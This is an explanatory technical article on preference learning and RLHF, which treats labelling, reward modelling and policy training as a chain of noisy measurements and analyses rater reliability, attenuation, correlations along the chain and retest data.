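# Preference learning as a chain of noisy measurements

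## From human values to a trained model in four steps

Preference learning trains AI models on comparisons. People compare two or more answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the ones they marked. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People use it because nobody can write a formula for a clear explanation or a tactful reply, but most people can pick the better of two. The standard method comes from OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which used the judgements of about 40 contractors to turn the language model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

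In 2026 human preference labels are one training signal among several. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check the answer, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes. For preferences, AI raters have become the default, according to Lambert in *Lecture 7* of a course on RLHF, though leading labs still treat their human preference data as an advantage that is hard for competitors to copy. Some recipes collect no new labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026), for example, trains its model against an existing open reward model.

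Preference learning is a chain of measurements, whatever the source of the labels. A labeller's judgement stands in for what people value, a fitted score stands in for that judgement, and training adjusts the model to raise the score. How well the trained model reflects what people value depends on the quality of each stand-in.

### One pair of answers

Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from the same course, gives a teaching example in which the prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. Answer A explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Answer B attributes the color to light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff". A rater reads both and picks A.

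The dataset records a label, which usually holds less information than the rater's judgment. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's early work on its Claude models had raters use an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, but Anthropic reduced each rating to a binary choice for training. The label is also only relative, so it can be "A over B" even when both answers are wrong.

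The next stage turns labels into scores. A reward model is usually a language model with an added output layer that produces a single number for a prompt and an answer. To fit it, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

Here R(A) and R(B) are the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding 10 to every score changes no probability, because only the gaps matter. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising −log P(chosen preferred to rejected), averaged over all the pairs. If the reward model starts with equal scores for the two sky answers, training on the label raises A's score and lowers B's, in smaller steps as the gap grows. Lambert calls the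 formula a useful approximation and "not a law of nature". Other models of choice would also work, but this one worked early and remained in use.

Labels are expensive, so developers collect several at a time. The InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. These pairs are not independent measurements, because one person judged them all in one sitting, based on one reading of the prompt. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together as if they were separate data points, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they had to process each prompt's pairs as one unit.

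Once fitted, the reward model scores answers that no rater has seen. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels on them. There are two common ways to move the policy (the language model that produces the answers) towards high scores. The simpler is best-of-n: draw n answers to a prompt, score them all, and keep the top one. This leaves the model's parameters alone. Reinforcement learning changes the parameters, so that high-scoring answers become more likely in the first place. In the version that Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, set out, the quantity to maximise is

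R(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

where x is the prompt, y the answer, ρ(y|x) the probability of that answer under the starting model, and π(y|x) its probability under the policy now. The subtracted term is a penalty on distance from the starting model, and its average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two. If the policy has come to produce some answer ten times as often as the starting model did, and β is 0.1, the answer loses 0.23 from its score. One reason Ziegler and colleagues give for the penalty is that it keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid.

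Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) places direct preference optimisation in a large family of such methods. It rewrites the reward in terms of the policy and fits the policy directly to the pairs. The stand-ins are the same, except that two of them are combined.

### Reliable and valid are different things

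The terms for judging a measurement come from psychological testing, and a bathroom scale can explain them. Suppose a doctor wants to know how much body fat each patient carries but has only the scale.

A patient who steps on a scale ten times gets ten slightly different readings. This variation is random error, and averaging removes it. The average over endless repetitions is called the patient's true score. Despite its name, the true score may not be what the doctor wants to know. If the scale reads two kilos heavy, the true score is two kilos too high. And if the doctor cares about body fat, a score for weight can rank a muscular patient above a flabby one. Both are systematic errors, which averaging can't remove because they repeat in every reading.

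Reliability is the share of the variance in the readings that comes from differences in true scores, from 0 to 1. If patients' true scores have a standard deviation of 12 kilos and the wobble has one of half a kilo, reliability is 144 / (144 + 0.25), or 0.998. Validity is how closely the readings track what the doctor wants to know, which a correlation can express. Say that weight correlates at 0.6 with body fat in this group. Then the scale is almost perfectly reliable and only moderately valid, and weighing everyone a hundred times would leave it that way. (Random error also drags down validity, by an amount that measurement theory can calculate.)

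The scale's extra two kilos do not affect a ranking, because they apply to everybody. Similarly, a rater's generosity to every answer does not affect a Bradley-Terry fit, because constants cancel. Systematic errors matter when they favour some answers over others, as a preference for longer answers does. Reliability also depends on both the scale and the people being weighed. If the same scale is used on a group whose true scores differ by only half a kilo, its reliability falls to 0.5. Preference data are often closer to this second group, because the answers in a pair tend to come from the same model. Ziegler and colleagues say that pairs of similar outputs are the least likely to have an unambiguous right answer, and such pairs made up much of their training data.

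A rater, like a scale, can be reliable without being valid. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", when the people who wrote the task also meant emotional support or practical use. This rater would give the same answers next month and pass a consistency check, but would still be measuring the wrong thing.

### Where value can leak out

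Four quantities mark the stages of the chain:

- V is the worth of an answer by the values the developers mean to train for.
- C is the average judgement of the whole population of raters.
- J is the judgement of one rater.
- R is the score from the reward model.

The four steps run from V to C, from C to J, from J to R, and from R to the trained policy.

The danger between V and C is shared error, where many raters err in the same direction on the same answer. Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, and their best-trained models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Raters preferred these copies to human-written summaries 84% of the time for the news articles and 96% for the Reddit posts. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy and said nothing against copying, and copied sentences are usually true. That could explain some of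 the preference, but not why raters turned down human-written summaries so consistently. The researchers concluded that raters had been evaluating something other than the intended quality. Checking for copying is quick, so a rater who mainly does that can get through a lot of work. More raters with the same habit would only have confirmed the result, as would a final evaluation by the same workforce, which Ziegler and colleagues call "perilous" for this reason.

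V is also not entirely fixed. The InstructGPT contractors judged prompts that other people had written, and had to guess what those people wanted. When labeling training data, the contractors put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation, the researchers told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were what the researchers really cared about. So by the researchers' own account, the training labels reflected somewhat different priorities from their own.

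The loss from C to J comes from differences between one rater and the rest. Some are stable, such as a preference for short answers, and others are temporary, such as skimming a paragraph late in the afternoon. With many raters per pair, most of these differences would average out. But to save money, Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labeled by only one contractor each, so in practice they used J in place of C.

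R differs from J because labels lose detail, the number of labels is limited, and the reward model can learn shortcuts. InstructGPT sometimes hedged at length on simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected their own instructions were the cause. They had asked raters to reward epistemic humility, so the raters may have rewarded hedging, and the reward model may have learned to do the same. Reward models also measure poorly in some areas. *Rufus-Air* left instruction-following prompts out of this training stage because its reward model couldn't reliably assess whether an answer met complex constraints.

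### What standard practice assumes

Ghafouri and colleagues spell out a measurement model that is implicit in RLHF. The model's assumptions are that each person has a preference about the answer, that the rating task captures that preference, and that pooling the ratings recovers the true signal when people disagree.

The assumption that raters hold a preference means that J has a true score worth knowing. Every rater has an average over repetitions, but if a rater clicks at random, that average carries no information about the answers. The assumption that the task captures the preference is about validity. The assumption about pooling requires that errors differ enough between raters to cancel and that C is the right thing to recover. Ouyang and colleagues doubt the latter in some cases. They suggest that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, the judgements of raters from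 that group might deserve more weight than a plain average gives them.

The classic justification for putting preferences on a single numerical scale is a 1947 theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern, which requires, among other things, that preferences be complete and never circular. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert argues that essentially none of the conditions hold in RLHF, since preferences drift, depend on framing, can be circular and have many dimensions. Ghafouri and colleagues treat the failure of these assumptions as a matter of degree. They consider the assumptions reasonable where raters share an understanding of the task, have stable views and use a rating interface that doesn't distort those views. They also say that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality plausibly qualify, as the sky pair surely does. The graded view seems more useful, because a score can predict choices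 well without satisfying the axioms exactly, and experiments can measure how well it does so. Its accuracy will vary with the kind of prompt, and Ghafouri and colleagues expect the most trouble with value-laden questions.

The Bradley-Terry fit does little to reveal a failure. Suppose A wins 75% of the time. Each rater may waver and choose A three times out of four, three-quarters of raters may firmly prefer A while the rest firmly prefer B, or everyone may prefer A but half of them guessed without reading. All three cases give the same best-fitting gap, log 3, or about 1.1. Statistical models with separate terms for each rater could distinguish some of these cases, but only with the right data, and Ghafouri and colleagues note that in the most widely used datasets the same person rarely rates the same answer twice.

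### The last step is selection

The steps from V to R are measurements, which can be good or bad but don't change the answers. The step from R to the policy selects answers because they scored well, which changes the problem.

Suppose the score R is the sum of an answer's real worth V and an error that averages zero across all possible answers. Suppose also that V and the error are independent and vary in the same way. If we draw sixteen answers and keep the one with the highest R, then by symmetry, half of its expected lead over the average answer is real worth and half is error. The chosen answer is still better than average in expectation, but its score overstates the improvement because selection favors positive errors. For the same reason, a doctor who weighed each patient once and picked the heaviest would, on average, overestimate that patient's weight.

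Reinforcement learning can select for high scores much more strongly than this. Ziegler and colleagues give an exact formula for the policy that would maximise their objective: it multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(R/β), where R is the answer's score, and rescales. They set the scores to have a standard deviation of 1 on the starting model's answers, and used β = 0.1 for news summaries. If two summaries were equally likely at the start and one scored a standard deviation higher, the optimal policy would produce the higher-scoring one about 22,000 times as often. Actual training stops short of the optimum, and in a test with a simulated rater their policies were still clearly below it. But training still favours higher scores, and does so equally strongly whether a score is higher because of error in R or because the answer is better.

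Selection also changes the answers being measured. A reward model's reliability and validity are specific to the answers it was checked on, usually the starting model's, and the policy produces different answers as it moves away from that model. Ziegler and colleagues therefore collected new labels on the policy's own answers during training and refitted the reward model 19 times. Each refit updates the measurement for the current policy, and then training starts selecting on it again.

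## How error adds up along a chain of measurements

Training can pass on only as much of V as R contains, however hard it selects on R. That amount depends on the links from V to C, from C to J and from J to R. Classical measurement theory has rules for combining these links, and the result depends heavily on whether the errors at different links are related.

A convenient measure of each link is the within-prompt correlation, the correlation among answers to the same prompt, because raters compare, and training chooses between, answers to one prompt. In a mixed dataset, a score could correlate well with V just by separating easy prompts, where most answers are fine, from hard ones, where most are poor, but that wouldn't help in choosing an answer. From here on, "correlation" means within-prompt correlation when applied to V, C, J and R.

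### Observed score, true score and error

The basic model comes from Charles Spearman, a former British army officer who published it in 1904 while he was still a graduate student in psychology. He split an observed score X into a true score T and an error E:

X = T + E

Revelle (2014), in *Charles Spearman*, counts this split among the founding statements of classical test theory. A true score is an average over repetitions, so it depends on what counts as a repetition. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, stress that no definition of a repetition is universally correct. The investigator has to choose one, and that choice determines what counts as error.

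Take a rater who dislikes bullet points. If a repetition means that she judges the same answer again next month, her dislike is part of her true score, and only her slips are error. If a repetition means that a new rater, drawn at random from the population, judges the answer, the true score is C, and her dislike is error along with her slips. The link from C to J needs the definition with new raters:

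J = C + E

By the definition of C, the error E averages zero over the population of raters for every answer. It is therefore uncorrelated with C, and the variances add:

reliability of J = var(C) / var(J) = var(C) / (var(C) + var(E))

With a reliability of 0.40, every 4 units of variance in C come with 6 units of error variance in a single rater's judgement.

A bias that all raters share is not part of E. Lee and Harris note that if a reliability coefficient includes the variance of such a bias at all, that variance belongs with the true-score variance and raises reliability. For example, raters who all like copied sentences, as Ziegler and colleagues' raters seemed to, will agree with each other more.

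### Random error weakens correlations

Now take two measures, X = T_X + E_X and Y = T_Y + E_Y. Assume that the two errors are uncorrelated with each other and with both true scores. The covariance of X and Y expands into four terms:

cov(X, Y) = cov(T_X, T_Y) + cov(T_X, E_Y) + cov(E_X, T_Y) + cov(E_X, E_Y)

The last three terms are zero, so error leaves the covariance alone. But a correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations, and error makes both of those larger. The standard deviation of X is that of T_X divided by the square root of X's reliability, and the same goes for Y. Substituting gives Spearman's attenuation formula:

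corr(X, Y) = corr(T_X, T_Y) × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error and its estimation*, simulate two quantities with a true correlation of 0.80 and add error to each with three-quarters of the quantity's variance. Each measure then has a reliability of 1/1.75, or 0.57, and the formula gives an observed correlation of 0.46. No increase in the number of observations can reduce the gap between the true and observed correlations, as Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* explains. A team that has raters judge ten times as many answers, once each, gets a more precise estimate of the same weakened correlation. To narrow the gap, it would need several independent judgements of each answer.

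Two special cases matter for preference data. If X is one rater's judgement and Y is its own true score, the true correlation is 1 and Y has a reliability of 1, so

corr(C, J) = √(reliability of J)

A single-rater reliability of 0.40 therefore gives corr(C, J) = 0.63. If X and Y are the judgements of two different raters with the same reliability, they have the same true score, and the correlation between them is √(0.40 × 0.40) = 0.40. So a rater's judgements correlate better with the average opinion than with another rater's judgements, because the other rater's judgements also contain errors.

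The square root of reliability also sets an upper limit on validity. *Reliability*, the Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter on AI measurement, describes reliability as necessary for validity. Under the attenuation formula's assumptions, one judgement with a reliability of 0.40 cannot correlate above 0.63 with V or with anything else. The limit rises more slowly as reliability increases. Raising reliability from 0.40 to 0.80 lifts the limit from 0.63 to 0.89, but going from 0.80 to perfect reliability adds only 0.11. For similar reasons, *A standard for test reliability in group research* concludes that raising reliability beyond 0.80 has only a limited effect on research results.

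### Correcting for attenuation

Researchers often want to know how strongly two true scores are related, and have only noisy measures of them. Dividing the observed correlation by the attenuation factor gives an estimate:

corr(T_X, T_Y) = corr(X, Y) / √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Suppose single crowd ratings correlate at 0.45 with single expert ratings of the same answers, and the reliabilities are 0.40 for the crowd and 0.80 for the experts. The attenuation factor is √(0.40 × 0.80), or about 0.57, and dividing 0.45 by it gives a corrected correlation of about 0.80. In this example, the crowd's average opinion correlates strongly with the experts' average opinion, even though one crowd member's rating predicts one expert's rating poorly.

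This matters because more raters will help if the observed correlation of 0.45 is mostly due to noise, but not if it is mostly due to the crowd and the experts wanting different things. The correction is easy to misuse, however, because it assumes that the errors are unrelated and that the reliabilities are accurate and reflect the same errors that weakened the correlation.

Related errors do the most damage. Saccenti and colleagues extend the formula to two measures that share part of their error. In the simplest case, where both measures have the same amount of each kind of error and the shared part pushes both scores in the same direction, the observed correlation is

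(ρ₀ + γ²) / (1 + ξ² + γ²)

where ρ₀ is the true correlation, ξ² is the variance of the separate error and γ² is the variance of the shared error, both relative to the variance of the true quantity. Let ρ₀ be zero and let ξ² and γ² both be 0.5. The observed correlation is then 0.25. With reliabilities of 0.5, the standard correction doubles this to 0.50, although the two quantities have nothing to do with each other. Saccenti and colleagues also show that shared error can turn a negative correlation positive. In preference data, length could play this role. If crowd workers and experts both reward long answers for their length, their ratings will correlate for that reason alone, and correcting for attenuation will make the correlation look even more impressive.

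Correcting a correlation with the wrong reliability also gives a misleading result. *Can Beauty be Measured with Photos*, a meta-analysis of static and dynamic ratings of physical attractiveness, reports an average correlation of 0.70 between the two kinds of rating. Correcting with a retest reliability of 0.73 raises this to 0.96, but a reliability of 0.84, from one of the studies in the meta-analysis, raises it only to 0.83. The choice determines whether the two ratings appear to measure practically the same judgement or only related ones. For preference labels, the equivalent choice is between asking the same rater twice and asking two raters. Slips and lasting differences in taste both lower a correlation based on single raters, so if the target is C, a reliability that reflects only slips will correct it too little.

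An estimate of reliability can also be too low. Johnson (1950) considered estimates from two supposedly equivalent forms of a test. If the forms differ in content, the correlation between them falls, but the test's correlations with other measures do not, so the correction for unreliability raises those correlations too much. A team that estimated reliability from two differently worded versions of its rating task could make this mistake. *Does the reliability of computational models truly improve with hierarchical modeling* shows the opposite error in a simulation. Estimating people's scores in two sessions jointly linked the errors in the two sessions, which made the test-retest correlation higher than the true one.

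Even when the assumptions hold, the corrected value can be very unstable. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* describes a simulation of psychological tasks with realistic noise and a true correlation of 0.80. The corrected correlations ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, even though a correlation cannot exceed 1. When the reliabilities are small, the correction divides an uncertain number by a small, uncertain one.

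Finally, the corrected correlation is an estimate for perfectly reliable measures, which nobody has. Schumacker's *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* lists several cautions from a 1996 paper by Muchinsky, including that the correction doesn't improve the quality of the measures or their predictive power. A developer who trains on single crowd ratings can't claim a validity of 0.80 just because the corrected correlation is 0.80. How close the developer gets to 0.80 depends on how the reward model handles the noise in those ratings.

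### Correlations multiply when the errors are unrelated

To follow V through several links, put each quantity on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let a be corr(V, C) and b be corr(C, J). Then J splits into a part that C predicts and a remainder:

J = b·C + e

The remainder e is always uncorrelated with C, because that is how regression works. The covariance of V and J is then

cov(V, J) = b·cov(V, C) + cov(V, e) = a·b + cov(V, e)

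If e is also uncorrelated with V, the last term vanishes and corr(V, J) = a·b. The same step works for the next link. If corr(J, R) is c, and the new error in R is uncorrelated with V, then

corr(V, R) = a · b · c

This product rule requires the error at each step to be unrelated to everything earlier in the chain, not just to the quantity immediately before it. Even with a correlation of 0.90 at each of four links, the end-to-end correlation is only 0.66. It can never be higher than the correlation at the weakest link, and a 10% increase in any link's correlation increases the end-to-end correlation by 10%.

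The assumption is much safer for some links than for others. It holds between C and J if the raters are a random sample of the population, because their errors then average zero for every answer and can't be related to any property of the answer, including its worth. A small team of contractors who share a background and an instruction manual is not such a sample. Nothing guarantees the assumption between the labels and R, because a reward model makes its errors on particular kinds of answers, and those kinds may be better or worse than the score suggests.

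### One chain, two very different answers

This example calculates its results from three assumed values, not from measurements. Suppose corr(V, C) is 0.80, so the raters' average opinion is a good but imperfect guide to worth. Suppose also that single-rater reliability is 0.40, which makes corr(C, J) 0.63, and that the correlation for the last link, to the reward model, is 0.85. Finally, suppose each error is unrelated to anything earlier in the chain.

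Suppose each step sees only one noisy rater. A rater forms a judgement J of an answer, and R is an imperfect copy of that judgement, with corr(J, R) = 0.85. The product rule gives

corr(V, R) = 0.80 × 0.63 × 0.85 = 0.43

This would describe a reward model that had memorised individual labels, including the mistakes. It also describes a system with no reward model, where one rater judges each answer and recording the judgment loses a little information.

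A reward model normally does something else. It fits one set of parameters to thousands of labels from many people. If a rater skims an answer and wrongly marks it down, that mistake will affect the scores of other answers only if similar mistakes recur on similar answers. Unrelated mistakes pull the parameters in different directions and largely cancel. The fitted score can then end up closer to C than any of the labels it was fitted to. In that case J doesn't stand between C and R in the chain, and the relevant last link is corr(C, R). If this is 0.85,

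corr(V, R) = 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68

In the pooled case, the reward model's correlation of 0.85 with C already includes the effect of rater noise. The noisier the ratings, the more labels the model needs to reach that correlation. The Spearman-Brown formula, which gives the reliability of an average, implies that the average of four such raters would also correlate with C at about 0.85.

| | R copies one noisy rater | R pools many raters |
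|---|---|---|
| corr(V, C) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Link assumed to be 0.85 | corr(J, R) | corr(C, R) |
| corr(C, R) | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| R with a new rater's judgement | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| corr(V, R) | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| corr(V, R) if the last link were perfect | 0.51 | 0.80 |

The two versions lead to different advice. If R copies single raters, rater noise is the worst problem in the chain. Even a flawless reward model would reach only 0.51, so a developer should pay for several judgements of each answer. If R pools many raters, random rater noise stops being the limit, given enough labels and a flexible enough model. The limit is then the 0.80 between V and C, which more labels from the same population cannot raise.

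Ordinary practice looks more like the pooled version than the copying version. InstructGPT had only one contractor's label for most comparisons, but it used all the contractors' labels in one fit, so the pooling happened across answers instead of within them. How well this works is an empirical question, and depends on how much of the raters' error is random. A quirk that half the contractors share will survive the fit, because it recurs on similar answers.

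### When the errors are related

If the errors may be related, the individual links no longer fix the end-to-end correlation. They only limit it. For two links with correlations a and b, the correlation between the ends must lie between

a·b − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and a·b + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

The LessWrong post *when is correlation transitive* proves this and shows that both ends of the range are attainable. The proof starts from the middle of the chain. Split V and R each into a part that C predicts and a remainder, with every term scaled to a standard deviation of 1:

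V = a·C + √(1 − a²)·w

R = b·C + √(1 − b²)·u

Here w is the part of an answer's worth that raters miss, and u is the part of the reward model's score that has nothing to do with rater opinion. Multiplying out gives

corr(V, R) = a·b + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) · corr(u, w)

The bound follows because the unknown correlation between u and w must lie between −1 and 1. The product rule is the case where this correlation is zero.

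With a = 0.80 and b = 0.85, the end-to-end correlation can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1.00. Cook (2019) explains in *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive* that a correlation is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. A correlation of 0.80 is an angle of 37 degrees, and 0.85 is 32 degrees. If the R arrow is on the opposite side of C from V, the angles add up to 69 degrees and the end-to-end correlation is 0.36. If R is on the same side as V, only 5 degrees separate R and V, and the correlation is almost 1.

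Length can again serve as an example. Suppose that raters' average opinion is a mixture of worth and an irrelevant liking for length L, where L is uncorrelated with V within a prompt:

C = 0.80·V + 0.60·L

Two reward models could both correlate with C at exactly 0.85:

R₁ = 0.36·V + 0.93·L

R₂ = 1.00·V + 0.09·L

R₁ exaggerates the raters' preference for longer answers, so its scores now depend mostly on length. R₂ barely reflects that preference, perhaps because the developers penalized long answers. Testing the two against raters' opinions can't show which is better, because both are equally close to C. That would require evidence about V itself, such as a careful check of whether the answers are correct.

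The bound gets worse as a chain gets longer. In the version where R copies one noisy rater, the three angles are 37, 51 and 32 degrees. They can add up to 119 degrees, which is a correlation of −0.49. So without an assumption about the errors, three reasonably strong links do not guarantee that higher scores go with better answers. For two links with positive correlations a and b, the guarantee holds only if a² + b² is greater than 1. If the two correlations are equal, each must be above 0.71.

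Cook notes that when both angles are small, meaning both correlations are close to 1, the product is a good approximation however the errors are related. For example, two links of 0.99 confine the result to between 0.96 and 1.00. Links of 0.80 and 0.85 are too weak for the product to be a reliable approximation.

Using the product as a first guess has some justification. *when is correlation transitive* also proves that if the three arrows point in random directions, subject to the given correlations, the average end-to-end correlation is exactly a·b. But this result assumes we know nothing else about the three quantities, and the discussion under the post points out that a causal account of what drives the correlations will give a better estimate. For reward models, we also know that a feature like length is much easier to learn than factual accuracy. If a reward model relies too much on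 easy features that are irrelevant to worth, and too little on hard ones that matter, u and w will be negatively correlated and the product will be too high. It seems reasonable to treat 0.68 as the end-to-end correlation if the reward model's errors are harmless, and to ask for evidence that they are.

### From percentage agreement to correlation

Preference datasets usually report how often raters agree (for example, "two raters chose the same answer 73% of the time") and rarely report correlations. Converting an agreement rate into a correlation requires an assumption about how judgements are distributed. The simplest assumption is a normal distribution.

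When a rater compares answers A and B, call J(A) − J(B) the rater's lean. The rater picks A if the lean is positive and B if it is negative. Suppose that two raters' leans are jointly normal with mean zero and correlation r. In the arrow picture, the raters are two arrows separated by an angle θ whose cosine is r. Each pair of answers is a random point from a round cloud centred where the arrows start, and a rater's lean is the point's position along that rater's arrow. The raters disagree if the point is on the positive side of one arrow and the negative side of the other. Such points fill two opposite wedges, each θ degrees wide, out of a full circle of 360. The chance of disagreement is therefore θ/180. With θ in radians instead, this gives

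P(same choice) = 1 − arccos(r)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

If r is 0, the arrows are at right angles and the raters agree half the time. If r is 0.5, the angle is 60 degrees and they agree two-thirds of the time.

For two equally noisy raters with unrelated errors, r is the single-rater reliability. A lean is the difference between two judgements. If the two answers are independent draws for the same prompt, subtracting doubles both the true-score variance and the error variance, so a lean has the same reliability as a single judgement. Inverting the formula gives the reliability for any rate of agreement. The table also includes corr(C, J), the square root of the reliability, and applies the formula to it to find how often a rater picks the answer that the whole population would prefer on average.

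| Two raters agree | Single-rater reliability | corr(C, J) | Rater picks the answer with the higher C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 0.40 | 0.63 | 72% |
| 73% | 0.66 | 0.81 | 80% |
| 77% | 0.75 | 0.87 | 83% |

These conversions are calculated from the normal model, not measured directly in experiments. Under that model, a small difference in agreement can mean a large difference in reliability. When agreement rises from 63% to 73%, the error variance falls from 1.5 to about 0.5 times the true-score variance.

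The conversion assumes that leans are normally distributed, both raters are equally noisy, their errors are unrelated, there are no ties, and all prompts are about equally hard to judge. Real data will violate all of these assumptions to some extent. If the raters are not equally noisy, r is √(reliability 1 × reliability 2), so an agreement rate of 63% could come from a careful rater with a reliability of 0.80 and a careless one with 0.20. If prompts vary in difficulty, the converted figure is somewhat too high. For example, if raters guessed on half the prompts and agreed 76% of the time on the rest, overall agreement would still be 63%, which converts to 0.40. The average reliability would be 0.36, and it would be zero on the prompts where they guessed. The conversion also counts any bias the raters share as true score, as does any estimate based on agreement between raters.

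The formula also applies to a reward model's accuracy, meaning how often it ranks a pair of answers correctly. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, assume that the score is a reference reward plus independent noise. Both are normal, with standard deviations σ_r for the reference reward and σ for the noise. They derive

accuracy = 1 − ∫₀^∞ (1/(σ_r√π)) · exp(−x²/(4σ_r²)) · Φ(−x/(√2·σ)) dx

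where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Wen and colleagues call this too complex to solve analytically and solve it numerically. In fact it has a simple closed form. Substituting u = x/(√2·σ_r) gives

accuracy = 1 − 2 ∫₀^∞ φ(u) · Φ(−u·σ_r/σ) du

where φ is the standard normal density. The integral is now the probability that a random point from a round normal cloud lands in a wedge with an angle of arctan(σ/σ_r). That probability is the angle divided by 2π, so

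accuracy = 1 − arctan(σ/σ_r)/π

The correlation between the score and the reference reward is ρ = σ_r/√(σ_r² + σ²), so arccos(ρ) = arctan(σ/σ_r). The accuracy is therefore 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, the same formula as for two raters.

Wen and colleagues pair accuracy with the ratio σ_r²/(σ_r² + σ²), which is the expected share of a high score that is real and not noise. This is ρ², the reliability of the score as a measure of the reference reward, so the two are linked directly:

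real share = sin²(π × (accuracy − 1/2))

An accuracy of 65% gives a real share of 21%, 75% gives 50%, and 90% gives 90%. The 75% case matches the earlier example of selection with equal amounts of worth and error. Actual reward models don't have to follow this curve, and some in Wen and colleagues' experiments didn't.

Their accuracy is measured against a noise-free reference, which nobody has for human preferences. Developers test against human labels, and noise in those labels lowers the measured accuracy. If single-rater reliability is 0.40, even a perfect reward model, with R equal to C, would match a new rater's choices only 72% of the time. In the worked example, the reward model that pools many raters would match a new rater 68% of the time, and the one that copies a single rater 61%. About 500 independent test pairs, labelled by raters who did not supply the training data, would usually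 be enough to distinguish the two. The same test cannot distinguish the two reward models that treat length differently, because both would match new raters 68% of the time, even though R₁ would pick the better answer in 62% of pairs and R₂ in 97%.

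## Whether the same rater gives the same judgement twice

When a new rater disagrees with a label, the two people may want different things, or one of them may have slipped. Asking the original rater again helps to separate these explanations. Split a rater's judgement of an answer into three parts:

J = C + D + e

Here D is the rater's lasting departure from the average opinion C (the dislike of bullet points, for example), and e is whatever changes from one occasion to the next. Test-retest reliability is the correlation between a rater's judgements of the same answers on two occasions. If the passing errors are independent, only C and D carry over, so

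test-retest reliability = (var(C) + var(D)) / var(J)

For two different raters, the numerator is only var(C), so on average raters can't agree with each other more than they agree with themselves. The validity of a single judgement can't exceed the square root of its retest reliability, and the same limit applies to every later link that relies on single judgements.

Retests are rare in preference data. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) notes that they take time and money, and that raters may get careless or relax their standards as they tire. Raters who are retested soon may remember and repeat their first answer, which makes them look more reliable than they are. After a longer interval, they may have changed their minds, and the retest counts a real change as error.

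In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), eight people rated the similarity of pairs of AI answers on a five-point scale. Each person rated three pairs again after at least 12 other items, with left and right reversed. The overall rating was identical in 16 of 24 cases and never changed by more than one point. However, the raters were judging similarity rather than preference, and the short interval may have made their ratings more consistent because they remembered their first answers.

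### Comparisons repeated after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on preference labels. It examines whether people like AI answers that draw on stored personal information. Participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one that the model wrote with access to notes about the participant's life and one that it wrote without them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

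| First choice | Preferred the same answer again | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41–74% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60–84% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57–77% |

The intervals are Wilson intervals calculated from the counts. They are too narrow, because they treat 75 choices by ten people as independent.

Under the normal model, 68% agreement corresponds to a retest reliability of about 0.54, so a single judgement could not correlate above 0.73 with anything else. That reliability is lower than one might expect, since people were judging answers to their own questions and the researchers had picked pairs with substantial differences. Some of the failures to repeat a choice may be mild, however, because the scale included "about the same" and moving to that option counts as a failure.

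Raters repeated their strong preferences more often than their weak ones, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, but with so few comparisons the 15-point difference could be due to chance. The researchers tested their reward model only on the "much better" pairs. Those labels are more reliable, but the test shows the model's accuracy only on choices that people found easy.

### Different scores for the same thing

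Ghafouri and colleagues claim more broadly that many labels reflect no preference at all. They reanalysed two datasets. In the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked to 21 language models and scored the answers on a slider from 1 to 100. In the second, *PluriHarms* (2026), US raters scored prompts rather than answers for harm, from 0 to 100.

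Neither PRISM nor PluriHarms includes a planned retest, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar prompts that the same person had rated. They called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, which is roughly one standard deviation of the differences within a rater. By this rule, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

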